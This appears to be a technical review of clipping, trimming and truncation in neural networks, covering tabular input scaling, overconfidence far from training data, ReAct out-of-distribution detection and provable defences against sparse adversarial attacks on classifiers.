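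### A dramatic average and its explanation

In *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared nine transforms on five networks, using 26 classification and 12 regression data sets. The networks were RealMLP, the MLP, the ResNet, the FT-Transformer, which uses attention between columns, and MLP-PLR, which first passes each value through a set of periodic functions. They tuned each combination of data set, network and transform with 100 trials, then trained the chosen configuration with 15 random seeds. In each table cell, the first number is for standardisation and the second is for robust scaling with smooth clipping. MAE is the mean absolute error, and R² is the share of the target's variance that the model explains.

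| Network | RMSE | MAE | R² | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 204.7 → 66.1 | 37.88 → 36.03 | 0.591 → 0.619 | 81.9% → 82.3% |
| ResNet | 79.2 → 62.1 | 35.47 → 34.26 | 0.641 → 0.640 | 81.9% → 82.5% |
| RealMLP | 56.85 → 55.87 | 30.33 → 30.25 | 0.686 → 0.689 | 83.3% → 83.8% |
| MLP-PLR | 61.19 → 61.70 | 33.59 → 33.16 | 0.675 → 0.681 | 82.1% → 82.3% |
| FT-Transformer | 57.13 → 57.40 | 30.73 → 30.90 | 0.682 → 0.673 | 81.6% → 81.9% |

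Smooth clipping modestly improves the MLP's R² and accuracy. The MLP's RMSE falls by two thirds, but Ye and colleagues warn against taking this drop at face value, because RMSE and MAE depend on the scale of each data set's target. The error on one data set with prices in the thousands can outweigh the errors on all the data sets whose targets are fractions. R² and accuracy do not have this problem.

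The MLP's MAE hardly changes, which suggests that a few enormous errors produced the high RMSE. A model that predicts 9,999 cases perfectly and is wrong by 20,000 on one more has an MAE of only 2 but an RMSE of 200. The variation between seeds supports this explanation. On at least one data set, the R² of the standardised MLP had a standard deviation above 0.2 across training runs that differed only in their seed. With smooth clipping, no data set had a standard deviation that high. Ye and colleagues also set negative values of R² to 0, so R² understates how badly the worst runs failed. Smooth clipping seems to have prevented rare, very large errors while changing the MLP's typical predictions very little.

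Other transforms did this almost as well. The MLP's average RMSE was 69.5 with a quantile transform and 74.7 with min–max scaling, which maps the smallest training value to 0 and the largest to 1. Min–max scaling has no flat region within the training range and, like standardisation, is linear, so a network can represent the same predictions with either. The difference between 74.7 with min–max scaling and 204.7 with standardisation can therefore only come from how training proceeds when some inputs are very large.

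Ye and colleagues also ranked the transforms for each combination of data set and network, giving 1 to the best, 0 to the worst and 0.5 to all when the differences were negligible. In regression, switching from standardisation to smooth clipping raised the MLP's average from 0.62 to 0.70 and left the ResNet's at 0.68. It lowered the FT-Transformer's from 0.67 to 0.61 and MLP-PLR's from 0.66 to 0.53, although the losses in R² for these two networks were small or absent.

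### Networks that already limit their inputs

These networks may respond so differently because of their designs, although neither study isolates the cause. The standard MLP and the ResNet consist largely of linear parts, so their predictions keep growing as an input becomes more extreme.

MLP-PLR passes each value through sines and cosines, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, so an extreme value cannot dominate the sum. It may still get the same code as an ordinary value, because sines and cosines repeat. The FT-Transformer turns each column into a vector and applies layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, between its layers and just before the output. A huge input can therefore change the direction of the final vector but barely increase its length. Clipping the inputs to these two networks adds a second limit and mostly removes detail.

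RealMLP also passes values through periodic functions, but it keeps the original value alongside the results, so an outlier can still get through. In regression, it limits its predictions to the range of the training targets. The simplified version in the comparison by Holzmüller and colleagues has neither the periodic functions nor the limit on predictions. This may explain why that version did almost 9% worse in regression without smooth clipping, while the RMSE of the full RealMLP in the other study changed by less than 2%.

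TabR's steady gains also have a plausible explanation. It searches for similar rows, and one extreme value can make a row look distant from all others, even those that match it in every other column.

### When the extreme value is the signal

Smooth clipping harms a model when the target keeps changing far from the centre of a column. Suppose the cost of a shipment is proportional to its weight, and two shipments have scaled weights of 10 and 20. Smooth clipping maps these to 2.873 and 2.967. To predict costs that differ by 10 units from inputs that differ by 0.093, the network needs a slope of about 107 in that region, compared with a slope of 1 near the centre. The function is invertible, so no information is lost, but networks learn gentle functions more easily than steep ones. This often matters less in classification. If every shipment above a scaled weight of 5 needs a special permit,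 the network only has to place 10 and 20 on the same side of a boundary.

Skewed columns make the problem more common. In a normally distributed column, about one value in 20,000 lies more than three interquartile ranges from the median. The share rises to 11% in a column whose logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, as might happen with company revenues. Smooth clipping then squeezes these values, most of them valid, into the top of its range. Taking logarithms first would avoid this.

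Ye and colleagues propose a transform that uses the target to decide where a column needs detail. Their supervised stretch divides the column into bins with equal numbers of cases and estimates how much the target changes across each bin. It then gives bin t a share of the output range equal to

w_t = S_t / (S₁ + … + S_T),

where S_t is the total change within the bin. If the target changes by 1, 1, 2 and 4 across four bins, the last bin gets half the range. With this transform, RealMLP reached an average R² of 0.736 in regression, compared with 0.689 with smooth clipping. On the data sets with mostly numerical columns the gap was wider, 0.906 against 0.816. These results don't show how much of the loss occurred in the tails, because the stretch also adds detail in the middle of a column. They do show that a fixed curve can cost accuracy that a transform fitted to the target keeps.

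The benchmarks also provide little evidence about extreme values that first appear after training, because random splits put outliers from the same source into both the training and test rows. Holzmüller and colleagues caution that their settings may not carry over to data whose distribution shifts.

### Outliers in tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained largely on synthetic tables. They predict missing labels in a new table from its labelled rows, without further training. *RoFE* (2026) describes how one such model, TabICL, preprocesses its inputs. TabICL standardises each column using the mean and standard deviation of the labelled rows, clips the result to between −100 and 100, applies a power transform to reduce skew, and then removes outliers.

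A limit of 100 standard deviations is very loose. Sample size caps how large a standardised value can be, so no labelled value can reach the limit unless the table has more than about 10,000 labelled rows. New rows can exceed it in a table of any size because they are not used to set the scale. The clip therefore mainly affects absurd entries in new rows and leaves ordinary outliers to the later steps.

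Developers also limit outliers in the synthetic tables. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the data generator for the second version of TabICL clamps outliers at 4 standard deviations, and *TabICLv2* (2026) lists outlier removal before standard scaling. A model that has seen few extreme values in pretraining has had little chance to learn how to handle them, which is a good reason to treat real tables similarly.

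The competing TabPFN family has moved away from fixed transforms. *TabPFN-3* (2026) averages predictions from several differently transformed copies of a table, with quantile normalisation among the transforms. Its September successor, described in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), uses neither quantile transforms nor robust scaling and relies on a richer learned encoding of each cell. Transforms added by users seem to make little difference to such models. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026), the second version of TabPFN scored 0.730 on untransformed columns and between 0.731 and 0.738 with five rescalings, and each figure had an uncertainty of about 0.026.

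### Attacks on tabular networks

All these comparisons measure accuracy on unaltered data, so higher accuracy is not evidence of resistance to attack. On normally distributed data, RealMLP's smooth clipping has an average slope of about 0.92 after robust scaling, so it would barely reduce small changes that an attacker made to many columns.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) attacked three other tabular networks, TabTransformer, RLN and VIME, on the tasks of detecting phishing addresses, risky loan applications and botnet traffic. The attacker may change a record by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, and the result must remain valid. For example, each feature must stay within its permitted range, and an applicant cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. These rules already exclude the absurd values that clipping handles best. The attack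 first tries two gradient-based methods, then runs a slower evolutionary search on the records that are still correctly classified.

On the loan data, the three networks performed almost identically without an attack, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) between 0.714 and 0.719. The attack reduced RLN's accuracy on the risky applications from 68.1% to 0.1%, VIME's from 66.6% to 6.6% and TabTransformer's from 70.6% to 13.5%. On botnet traffic, where all three had an AUC above 0.97, the attack reduced VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to 40.8% but did not reduce TabTransformer's. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples, kept RLN's accuracy under attack at 66.1% on the loan data.

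Simonetto and colleagues varied the architecture, the training and the attacker's knowledge, but did not compare ways of scaling the inputs. Neither of the two studies of smooth clipping tested its networks under attack, so none of the three measures how robust scaling with smooth clipping performs under attack.

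## Clipping activations on inputs unlike the training data

A classifier in use may receive an input unlike anything in its training data, such as a picture of an object from none of its classes, or a record with values far outside the usual range. Randomly splitting one data set into training and test rows, as the tabular benchmarks did, rarely produces such inputs. Ideally, the classifier would have low confidence on such inputs, so that a person or a backup system could take over. In ReLU networks, confidence instead tends towards certainty as an input becomes more extreme.

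### Why confidence grows with distance

A classifier computes a score f_k for each of its K classes. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, giving class k the probability e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)). The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the linear parts of networks for confident predictions on random noise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved a precise version of this idea in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018).

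A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so it either outputs zero or passes its input z on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network computes f(x) = Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and vector a. The points where units switch divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a. Such a function is called piecewise affine.

Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it away from the origin along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and return to it later. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for that class, and the probability of class k is

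1 / (1 + Σ_(j≠k) exp[α(v_j − v_k)·x + a_j − a_k]).

For the class with the largest v_k·x, every exponent falls without limit as α grows, so the probability tends to 1.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and average or max pooling. It does not cover tanh units or layer normalisation, which are not piecewise affine. It also requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a normally trained network. The result holds for "almost any" x because two classes could tie exactly in a few directions. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit.

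A network with two inputs and two classes is enough to show the effect. The score of class A is max(0, x₁ − x₂), the score of class B is max(0, x₂ − 1), and the starting input is (1, 0.8).

| Factor α | Input | Score of A | Score of B | Confidence | Confidence with inputs clipped at ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0 | 55.0% for A | 55.0% for A |
| 3 | (3, 2.4) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 69.0% for B | 69.0% for B |
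| 10 | (10, 8) | 2 | 7 | 99.3% for B | 88.1% for B |
| 100 | (100, 80) | 20 | 79 | over 99.999% for B | 88.1% for B |

The unit for class B switches on at α = 1.25. No unit switches after that, and B's lead over A is 0.6α − 1. The starting input (−2, −1) is an exception to the theorem. Both units are off at every scale, both rows of V are zero, and the confidence stays at 50%.

A common correction for overconfidence divides all scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. This does not solve the problem, because a larger input still reaches the same confidence. Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because the inputs that cause the problem have high confidence.

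### What bounded inputs change

Clipping each input breaks the last condition of the theorem. As α grows, each non-zero feature reaches its upper or lower limit and stays there, so the clipped input ends at a corner of a box. With tanh, the transformed input approaches a corner without reaching it. In the example, every input with two positive features ends at (3, 3), where the confidence in B is 88.1%.

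Clipping does not guarantee low confidence at that corner. If training had produced output weights five times as large, the confidence there would be 99.995%. On a closed box, the scores of any two classes can differ by at most a finite amount G, which limits the confidence to 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−G)) for K classes. With ten classes and G = 10, this limit is 99.96%, which is too high to be useful as a warning.

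The corners are still far from the training data. With 1,000 independent standardised features clipped at ±3, a corner is about 95 units from the centre, while a typical case is about 32. Training gives the network no information about what to predict there. A function that returns to zero, such as wrapping, would instead send the input to the centre, and the network would predict whatever it predicts for a case that is average on every feature.

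Images provide a direct test because their pixel values already lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform random noise and then clipped them back to that range. Scaling by 8, for example, leaves seven in eight pixel values at 1 after clipping, so the image is mostly white. Ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to 98.7% of the clipped images on MNIST and to between 99.8% and 99.9% on three colour image datasets. Clipping at 0 and 1 leaves every training image unchanged, so a network trained with this clipping layer would have learned the same weights.

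Low confidence has to come from training or from a different architecture. Hein and colleagues trained networks on both real images and noise, and penalised any confidence on the noise. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the minimum with ten classes. But when they altered the noise images by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network more confident, the average rose to 98.5%. They then penalised the most confident prediction within that distance of each noise image, which kept the average at 11.2%. The error on the ordinary test images was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for a normally trained network.

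This second kind of training also reduced the share of overconfident predictions on the scaled and clipped noise from 99.9% to 3.4% for the network trained on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for the one trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Without clipping, scaling could still raise the CIFAR-10 network's confidence to 99.9%, typically with a factor of about 45. Bounding the inputs therefore helps such training because confidence has to be kept low only in a limited region. On real photographs, the effect depended on how closely they resembled the training data. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 80.0% to 26.3% on SVHN, but stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10 with different classes.

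### Clipping before the final scores

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) clips activations deeper inside the network to improve out-of-distribution detection, which is recognising inputs that belong to none of the training classes. A detector scores each input and accepts it as familiar if the score exceeds a threshold. The usual error measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

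A network's class scores are linear combinations of the outputs, or activations, of its penultimate layer. ReAct replaces each of these activations h with min(h, c), where c is a percentile of the activations on training data, usually the 90th, and then computes a detection score from the resulting class scores f_1, …, f_K. Sun and colleagues mainly used the energy score, log(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)), which is close to the largest class score when that score is much higher than the others.

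Researchers have noticed that unfamiliar images produce a few unusually large activations. If the detection score is the sum of three activations, a familiar image with activations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 2.3, and an unfamiliar one with 0.1, 0.2 and 6.0 scores 6.3, so the detector ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar. Clipping each activation at 1 leaves the first score at 2.3 and reduces the second to 1.3.

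ReLU activations cannot fall below 0, so clipping them from above bounds them on both sides. This limits every class score, so Hein and colleagues' theorem no longer applies. ReAct also leaves the trained weights unchanged, so the network cannot offset the clipping with larger weights, as it can when it trains on squeezed inputs.

Batch normalisation, which standardises activations using means and variances from the training data, seems to be part of the cause. When Sun and colleagues used statistics from a batch of unfamiliar images instead, the unusual activations disappeared. But batch normalisation cannot be the only cause, because networks with two other kinds of normalisation showed a similar pattern, and ReAct helped those networks too.

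The main test used a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures, restricted to categories that ImageNet lacks. The choice of percentile for the limit strongly affected the results. At the 90th percentile, the average FPR95 fell from 58.41% to 31.43%. It fell most on iNaturalist, from 55.72% to 20.38%, and least on Textures, from 53.72% to 47.30%.

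| Percentile | Limit c | Unfamiliar images accepted (FPR95) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 75.12% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 74.76% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 73.75% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 67.14% |

A limit that is too low also removes the differences between familiar images, which harms both detection and classification. Clipping at the 90th percentile lowers accuracy by 1.33 percentage points. This loss is avoidable because, as Sun and colleagues note, the network can classify an image using the original activations once the detector has accepted it.

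The gains were more modest on smaller images. The average FPR95 fell from 71.93% to 59.61% on CIFAR-100 and from 35.60% to 32.91% on CIFAR-10.

### Later benchmarks

These results date from 2021, and newer tests are more mixed. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) compared the energy score with and without ReAct on eight combinations of data set and network. They used a wider range of unfamiliar images, including some that closely resemble the training classes, and tuned ReAct's limit on separate unfamiliar images.

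| Training data | Network | FPR95, energy score | FPR95, with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 48.24% | 51.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.26% | 54.93% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | 45.01% | 42.10% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 50.46% | 42.46% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 72.29% | 49.01% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T | 83.03% | 69.45% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 93.29% | 64.06% |
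| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 88.48% | 66.15% |

ReAct still helps in seven of the eight cases. It helps most on newer networks where the plain energy score performs badly, but even there the detector accepts between 49% and 69% of the unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 result contradicts ReAct's premise, because the strongest activations were weaker on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Clipping the largest values therefore removes more signal from the familiar images.

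Guglielmo and Masana propose replacing each activation with the average training activation of the same rank, so the largest activation becomes the average largest one. This raises activations that are low for their rank and lowers those that are high. The method has no limit to tune, and it reduced FPR95 to 40.16% on CIFAR-10 and to 55.19% on ViT-B/16. On ResNet-50 it was only slightly better than ReAct, at 40.92%. SCALE, which multiplies activations instead of clipping them, reached 34.02%.

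ReAct's performance also depends on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Some modern training methods raise accuracy by blending training images or pasting parts of one into another. ReAct performed markedly worse on the more accurate networks, while some other detectors hardly changed. Krumpl and colleagues attribute such declines to strong regularisation, which compresses the activations and makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

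*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) likewise found that the best detector depends on the geometry of a network's internal features. The paper used measurements of that geometry to shortlist detectors for new networks without needing unfamiliar data.

The evidence is weaker outside photography. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), a study of brain–computer interfaces, reports that clipping at the 90th percentile significantly improved only one detector on one data set.

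Images close to the training classes remain difficult for all these methods. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that were mislabelled and belonged to none of its classes. They tested eight classifiers trained on ImageNet with 21 detectors, including the energy score with ReAct. The best combination still accepted 64.4% of these images. For six of the eight classifiers, the best detector measured the distance from the training data in the network's feature space.

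### Clipping silently or flagging the input

Clipping gives the model a usable number but removes the evidence that something was wrong. Suppose a hospital's temperature readings have a median of 37.0 °C and a robust standard deviation of 0.4 °C. A genuine reading of 41.0 lies 10 standard deviations above the median, and a reading of 370, with its decimal point missing, lies more than 800 above it. Clipping at 3 standard deviations turns both into 38.2, a mild fever. Wrapping turns both into 37.0, which is correct for the typing error but makes a patient in danger look healthy. After either transform, later stages of the model cannot use this value to distinguish the two patients.

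A range check on the raw value can distinguish impossible readings from unusual but possible ones. A rule that human body temperature lies between 25 and 45 °C would flag a reading of 370 for correction and accept one of 41.0. The check must come before the transform, and it works even when the network's confidence is misleadingly high. But it does not help with a photograph of an animal absent from the training data, because every pixel value is ordinary. Detecting that image requires a method that uses the network's internal features, such as ReAct.

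Flagging also creates work, because someone has to deal with the flagged cases, and most of them may be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar and the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones, it wrongly flags 495. At the FPR95 values that Sun and colleagues reported, it also flags about 42 of the unfamiliar images without ReAct and 69 with it, so even with ReAct only about one flag in eight is correct.

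In tables with many columns, scattered errors can affect almost every record, so flagging every record that contains an extreme value is often impractical. The system can instead clip extreme values, keep track of what it clipped, and flag for review only the records with unusually many clipped values, handling the rest automatically. With 1,000 independent, normally distributed features and limits of ±3 standard deviations, an ordinary record has about three clipped values. A record with 200 probably has a more serious problem than a few bad measurements.

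## Trimming and clipping against attacks on a few features

An attacker who can change only a few features must change them a lot to move a score that depends on hundreds of others. The altered values then look like ordinary outliers. Limiting extreme contributions did little against small changes to every feature, but it provably helps here, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

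*Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) studies an attacker who sees the input and its true label and can change up to k of the d features to any values (an ℓ0 budget of k). The paper lists text, malware and physical attacks on object detectors as settings where attackers change only a small part of the input.

The data come from a Gaussian mixture model. Each case has a label y of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its features follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and the same spread in both classes. If the features are independent within each class, the ratio νᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ measures how informative feature i is, where σᵢ is the feature's standard deviation. Delgosha and colleagues fix the Euclidean length of the vector ν at 1. The best classifier on unaltered data is then wrong in Φ̄(1) = 15.9% of cases, where Φ̄(z)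 is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

That classifier is linear, with weight wᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ² on feature i, and predicts the sign of w·x. An attacker with a budget of 1 can produce any score by changing one feature with a non-zero weight, so no linear classifier can do better than guessing.

### Removing the largest and smallest products

The defence replaces the sum w·x with a truncated inner product. It multiplies each feature by its weight, sorts the d products, removes the k largest and the k smallest, which statisticians call trimming, and adds up the rest.

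Suppose eleven products are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, and a positive sum is correct. The attacker turns the largest products into −50, one after another.

| Products changed to −50 | Plain sum | Trimming, k = 1 | Trimming, k = 2 | Clipping at ±0.5 | Clipping at ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | −48.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
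| 0.5 and 0.4 | −99.1 | −49.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5, 0.4 and one 0.3 | −149.4 | −99.7 | −49.9 | −0.9 | −0.1 |

Trimming fails abruptly when the attacker changes more products than trimming removes at each end. One false product then stays in the sum, and the attacker can make it as large as necessary. With clipping at ±0.5, each change lowers the sum by at most 1, however extreme the new value.

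Sums of −0.1 and −49.4 give the same wrong decision in a single case, but the two defences differ over many cases. An attacker who changes two features can always defeat trimming with k = 1, but cannot defeat clipping at ±0.5 if the clipped sum was above 2 before the attack. A tighter limit reduces the harm from each change but also removes more of the genuine signal, as the last column shows.

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, give the exact worst case for trimming. If no weight is zero, the lowest truncated sum that an attacker can force with k changes is the sum of the d − 2k smallest original products. The attacker makes the k largest products extremely negative. Trimming removes these from the bottom of the list, but it also removes the k largest unchanged products from the top. In the example,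 a single change can therefore remove at most the 0.5 and the 0.4, which leaves 0.9.

A correct decision withstands changes to k features only if it would still be correct without its 2k most favourable products, so trimming requires redundant features. If k or fewer features have non-zero weights, the truncated sum is always zero.

### Why knowing the defence does not defeat it

The original proof uses a simpler inequality. If every product of the unaltered input is at most M in absolute value, the truncated sum of the altered input differs from the plain sum of the original input by at most 8kM.

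An altered product above M or below −M is more extreme than every genuine product. The attacker can create at most k of these, so trimming removes them all, and any altered product that remains lies between −M and M. The attack can still change which genuine products trimming removes. Delgosha and colleagues show that the attack changes the truncated sum by at most 6kM in total, and that trimming the unaltered input changes its sum by at most 2kM.

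This inequality holds for every permitted alteration, including those an attacker chooses after studying the weights, the value of k and the trimming rule. The robust error in the theorems likewise counts a case as wrong if any alteration within the budget would fool the classifier, so it includes adaptive attacks and the defence does not need to be kept secret.

A similar argument applies to clipping, which Delgosha and colleagues do not analyse. Clipping the products at ±M leaves the unaltered sum unchanged, and each altered product can shift it by at most 2M, so k changes shift it by at most 2kM. The defender does not need to know k for this guarantee, but must choose M to suit the scale of the genuine products, whereas trimming adapts to that scale automatically.

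### How many changes the defence can withstand

The full method, FilTrun, first discards some features and then applies trimming to the rest. Let F be the set of features it keeps. When the features are independent within each class, Delgosha and colleagues prove that

robust error ≤ 1/√(2 ln d) + Φ̄(‖ν_F‖₂ − 16k√(2 ln d) · ‖ν_F‖∞/‖ν_F‖₂).

Here ‖ν_F‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the kept part of ν, and ‖ν_F‖∞ is its largest entry in absolute value. The first term accounts for unusually large products in the unaltered data. The fraction inside Φ̄ is the effect of the attack, and it is smallest when the signal is spread evenly over many features.

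If all d features are equally informative, each νᵢ is 1/√d and FilTrun keeps all of them. As d grows, the error then approaches 15.9%, the same as without an attack, provided that k grows more slowly than √(d/ln d).

The guarantee is useful only for inputs with very many features. With a million equally informative features, the bound is 37% for one changed feature and exceeds 50% for six or more. With 784 features, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, it exceeds 100% even for one change. FilTrun may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

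Delgosha and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every classifier, by constructing an attack that erases information. The attacker leaves a feature's value alone if it is more likely under the wrong label than under the true one. If it is more likely under the true label, the attacker keeps it with probability equal to its likelihood under the wrong label divided by its likelihood under the true label, and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. The resulting values have the same distribution under both labels, so they contain no information about the label.

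When all features are equally informative, this attack changes about 0.8√d of them on average, or 80 out of 10,000. If the features have a standard deviation of 1, the replacement values are unremarkable, so neither trimming nor clipping would treat them differently from other values. The paper proves that no classifier can have an error below 1/2 − 1/ln d against a budget of √d · ln d. Together, the two bounds show that any defence can withstand at most around √d changes, up to logarithmic factors.

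### Why FilTrun discards the strongest features

FilTrun discards features that are too informative to be safe. Suppose 100 strong features supply half of the squared length of ν, and a million weak ones supply the other half. The erasing attack needs to change only about six of the strong features on average, but about 560 of the weak ones. An attacker who can change 20 features can therefore make the strong group useless, and no classifier can have an error below about 24%, the best possible with the weak group alone.

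Discarding the strong features raises the error on unaltered data from 15.9% to 24%, but keeping them would make the error under attack much higher. With k = 20, the attack can make the classifier lose its 40 most favourable products. If FilTrun uses all the features with their usual weights, those products add up to about 2.9, while the whole score averages only 1, so most decisions would be wrong. If it discards the strong features, it loses only about 0.12 from an average score of 0.5, and the error is about 29%.

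Delgosha and colleagues illustrate the same step with a single strong feature, and report that discarding it raises the budget the classifier can withstand from roughly d^(1/3) to roughly d^(1/2). This example is less convincing, because their inequality counts each of the k changes as if it affected the largest product. In the exact worst case, the classifier loses the strong feature's product only once, which has little effect on the score. Discarding features matters when many of them are strong.

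The robust error can also rise smoothly with the budget instead of jumping at one critical value. This happens in another of the paper's examples, where groups of features with very different strengths contribute equally to the signal. The best achievable error in that example reaches about 24% at a budget of roughly d^(1/4).

FilTrun is optimal as the number of features goes to infinity, provided the features are independent within each class. Using it requires knowing μ, the covariances and the attacker's budget. For correlated features, Delgosha and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds but leave a gap between them.

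### Truncation in neural networks

Papers on this defence repeat an earlier claim that every piecewise linear classifier, including a ReLU network, fails completely against ℓ0 attacks. This cannot be literally true, because the defence's own truncated inner product is piecewise linear, being an ordinary sum as long as the order of the products stays the same. The claim is better understood as a warning about ReLU networks as people usually build and train them.

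Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, put truncation into the first layer of a network, where each unit trims the products of its weights and inputs before adding them. Choosing which features to discard would require searching a huge number of subsets, so they use adversarial training instead, which can shrink the weights of fragile features towards zero.

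They prove that in the Gaussian model, the number of changed features that a truncated linear classifier with the best possible weights can withstand grows as nearly the same power of d, the total number of features, as it does for the best possible classifier. This ignores logarithmic factors, which can be large. With a million features, the proof doesn't rule out that the truncated classifier withstands less than 1/3,000 as many changed features as the best possible classifier.

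The experiments used a fully connected network on MNIST and VGG-19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. For VGG-19, truncation came before the first convolutional layer. The attack, Sparse-RS, searches at random for a set of pixels that changes the prediction when altered, and uses only the network's output scores. Training used attacks on 10 pixels with 300 queries to the network per image, and the tests allowed up to 5,000 queries. The attacker could set pixels to values up to 100 times the normal range. All the networks in the table had adversarial training.

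| Data and truncation | Clean accuracy | Pixels changed | Robust accuracy, 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 98.02% | 3, 5 or 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, k = 10 | 98.73% | 3 | 95.51% | 94.73% | 92.97% |
| MNIST, k = 10 | 98.73% | 5 | 93.55% | 89.65% | 81.84% |
| MNIST, k = 10 | 98.73% | 8 | 85.94% | 73.24% | 58.79% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 87.68% | 3 | 64.45% | 52.73% | 39.65% |
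| CIFAR-10, none | 87.68% | 8 | 52.92% | 40.23% | 26.36% |
| CIFAR-10, k = 10 | 87.27% | 3 | 77.73% | 71.67% | 67.77% |
| CIFAR-10, k = 10 | 87.27% | 8 | 70.70% | 61.33% | 53.13% |

Truncation barely reduces clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, the networks reached 99.3% on MNIST and about 91% on CIFAR-10, so most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from that training. Robust accuracy was still falling at 5,000 queries, particularly with 8 changed pixels. A longer search would probably find more adversarial examples, so the measured values are upper estimates of the true robust accuracy.

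Letting pixels take values far outside the normal range also favours truncation, because those are the values it removes most easily. A second attack tries to change as few pixels as possible. With the wide range on MNIST, it had to change a median of 1 pixel without truncation and 17 with it. Within the normal range, the medians were 13 and 21. On CIFAR-10, the medians without and with truncation were 2 and 11 for the wide range, and 3 and 17 for the normal range.

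### Stronger tests with ordinary pixel values

Beliaev, Delgosha and colleagues (2024) use a simpler design in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, a revised version of the earlier paper. The network multiplies each input value by one learned weight and sets the k largest and k smallest products to zero. This keeps the pixels in their places for the convolutional layers. They tested k = 12 and k = 50 on 100 images from each data set. Truncation and adversarial training each improved robust accuracy separately, and the combination worked best.

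In the main test, the attacker could change 12 pixels within the normal range and had 10,000 queries and five restarts. Truncated networks had the best robust accuracy, 50% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10. With only 100 images, the statistical uncertainty is about ±5 percentage points. On MNIST, truncation lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

Beliaev and colleagues attribute the weaker result on MNIST to its mostly black and white pixels. A pixel changed from black to white has the same value as many unaltered pixels, so its product may not stand out. Intermediate tones are common in CIFAR-10, so trimming can detect more of the altered pixels there. When the attack minimised the number of changed pixels, truncation improved on adversarial training alone for CIFAR-10 but not for MNIST.

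Widening the permitted pixel range from [0, 1] to [−50, 50] raised the robust accuracy of the networks with k = 50, which suggests that the attack was too weak. A wider range cannot make the best possible attack worse, since every original alteration is still allowed. But the random search had more options to try and wasted many queries on extreme values that truncation removed.

They designed no adaptive attack, arguing that Sparse-RS was already very effective. But they concede that an attacker who knows the learned weights could choose less extreme values that avoid truncation. The proof for the linear classifier does not rule this out, because here the products feed many further layers instead of a single sum. A moderate false value that survives truncation could distort the output of those layers more than a value that truncation sets to zero.

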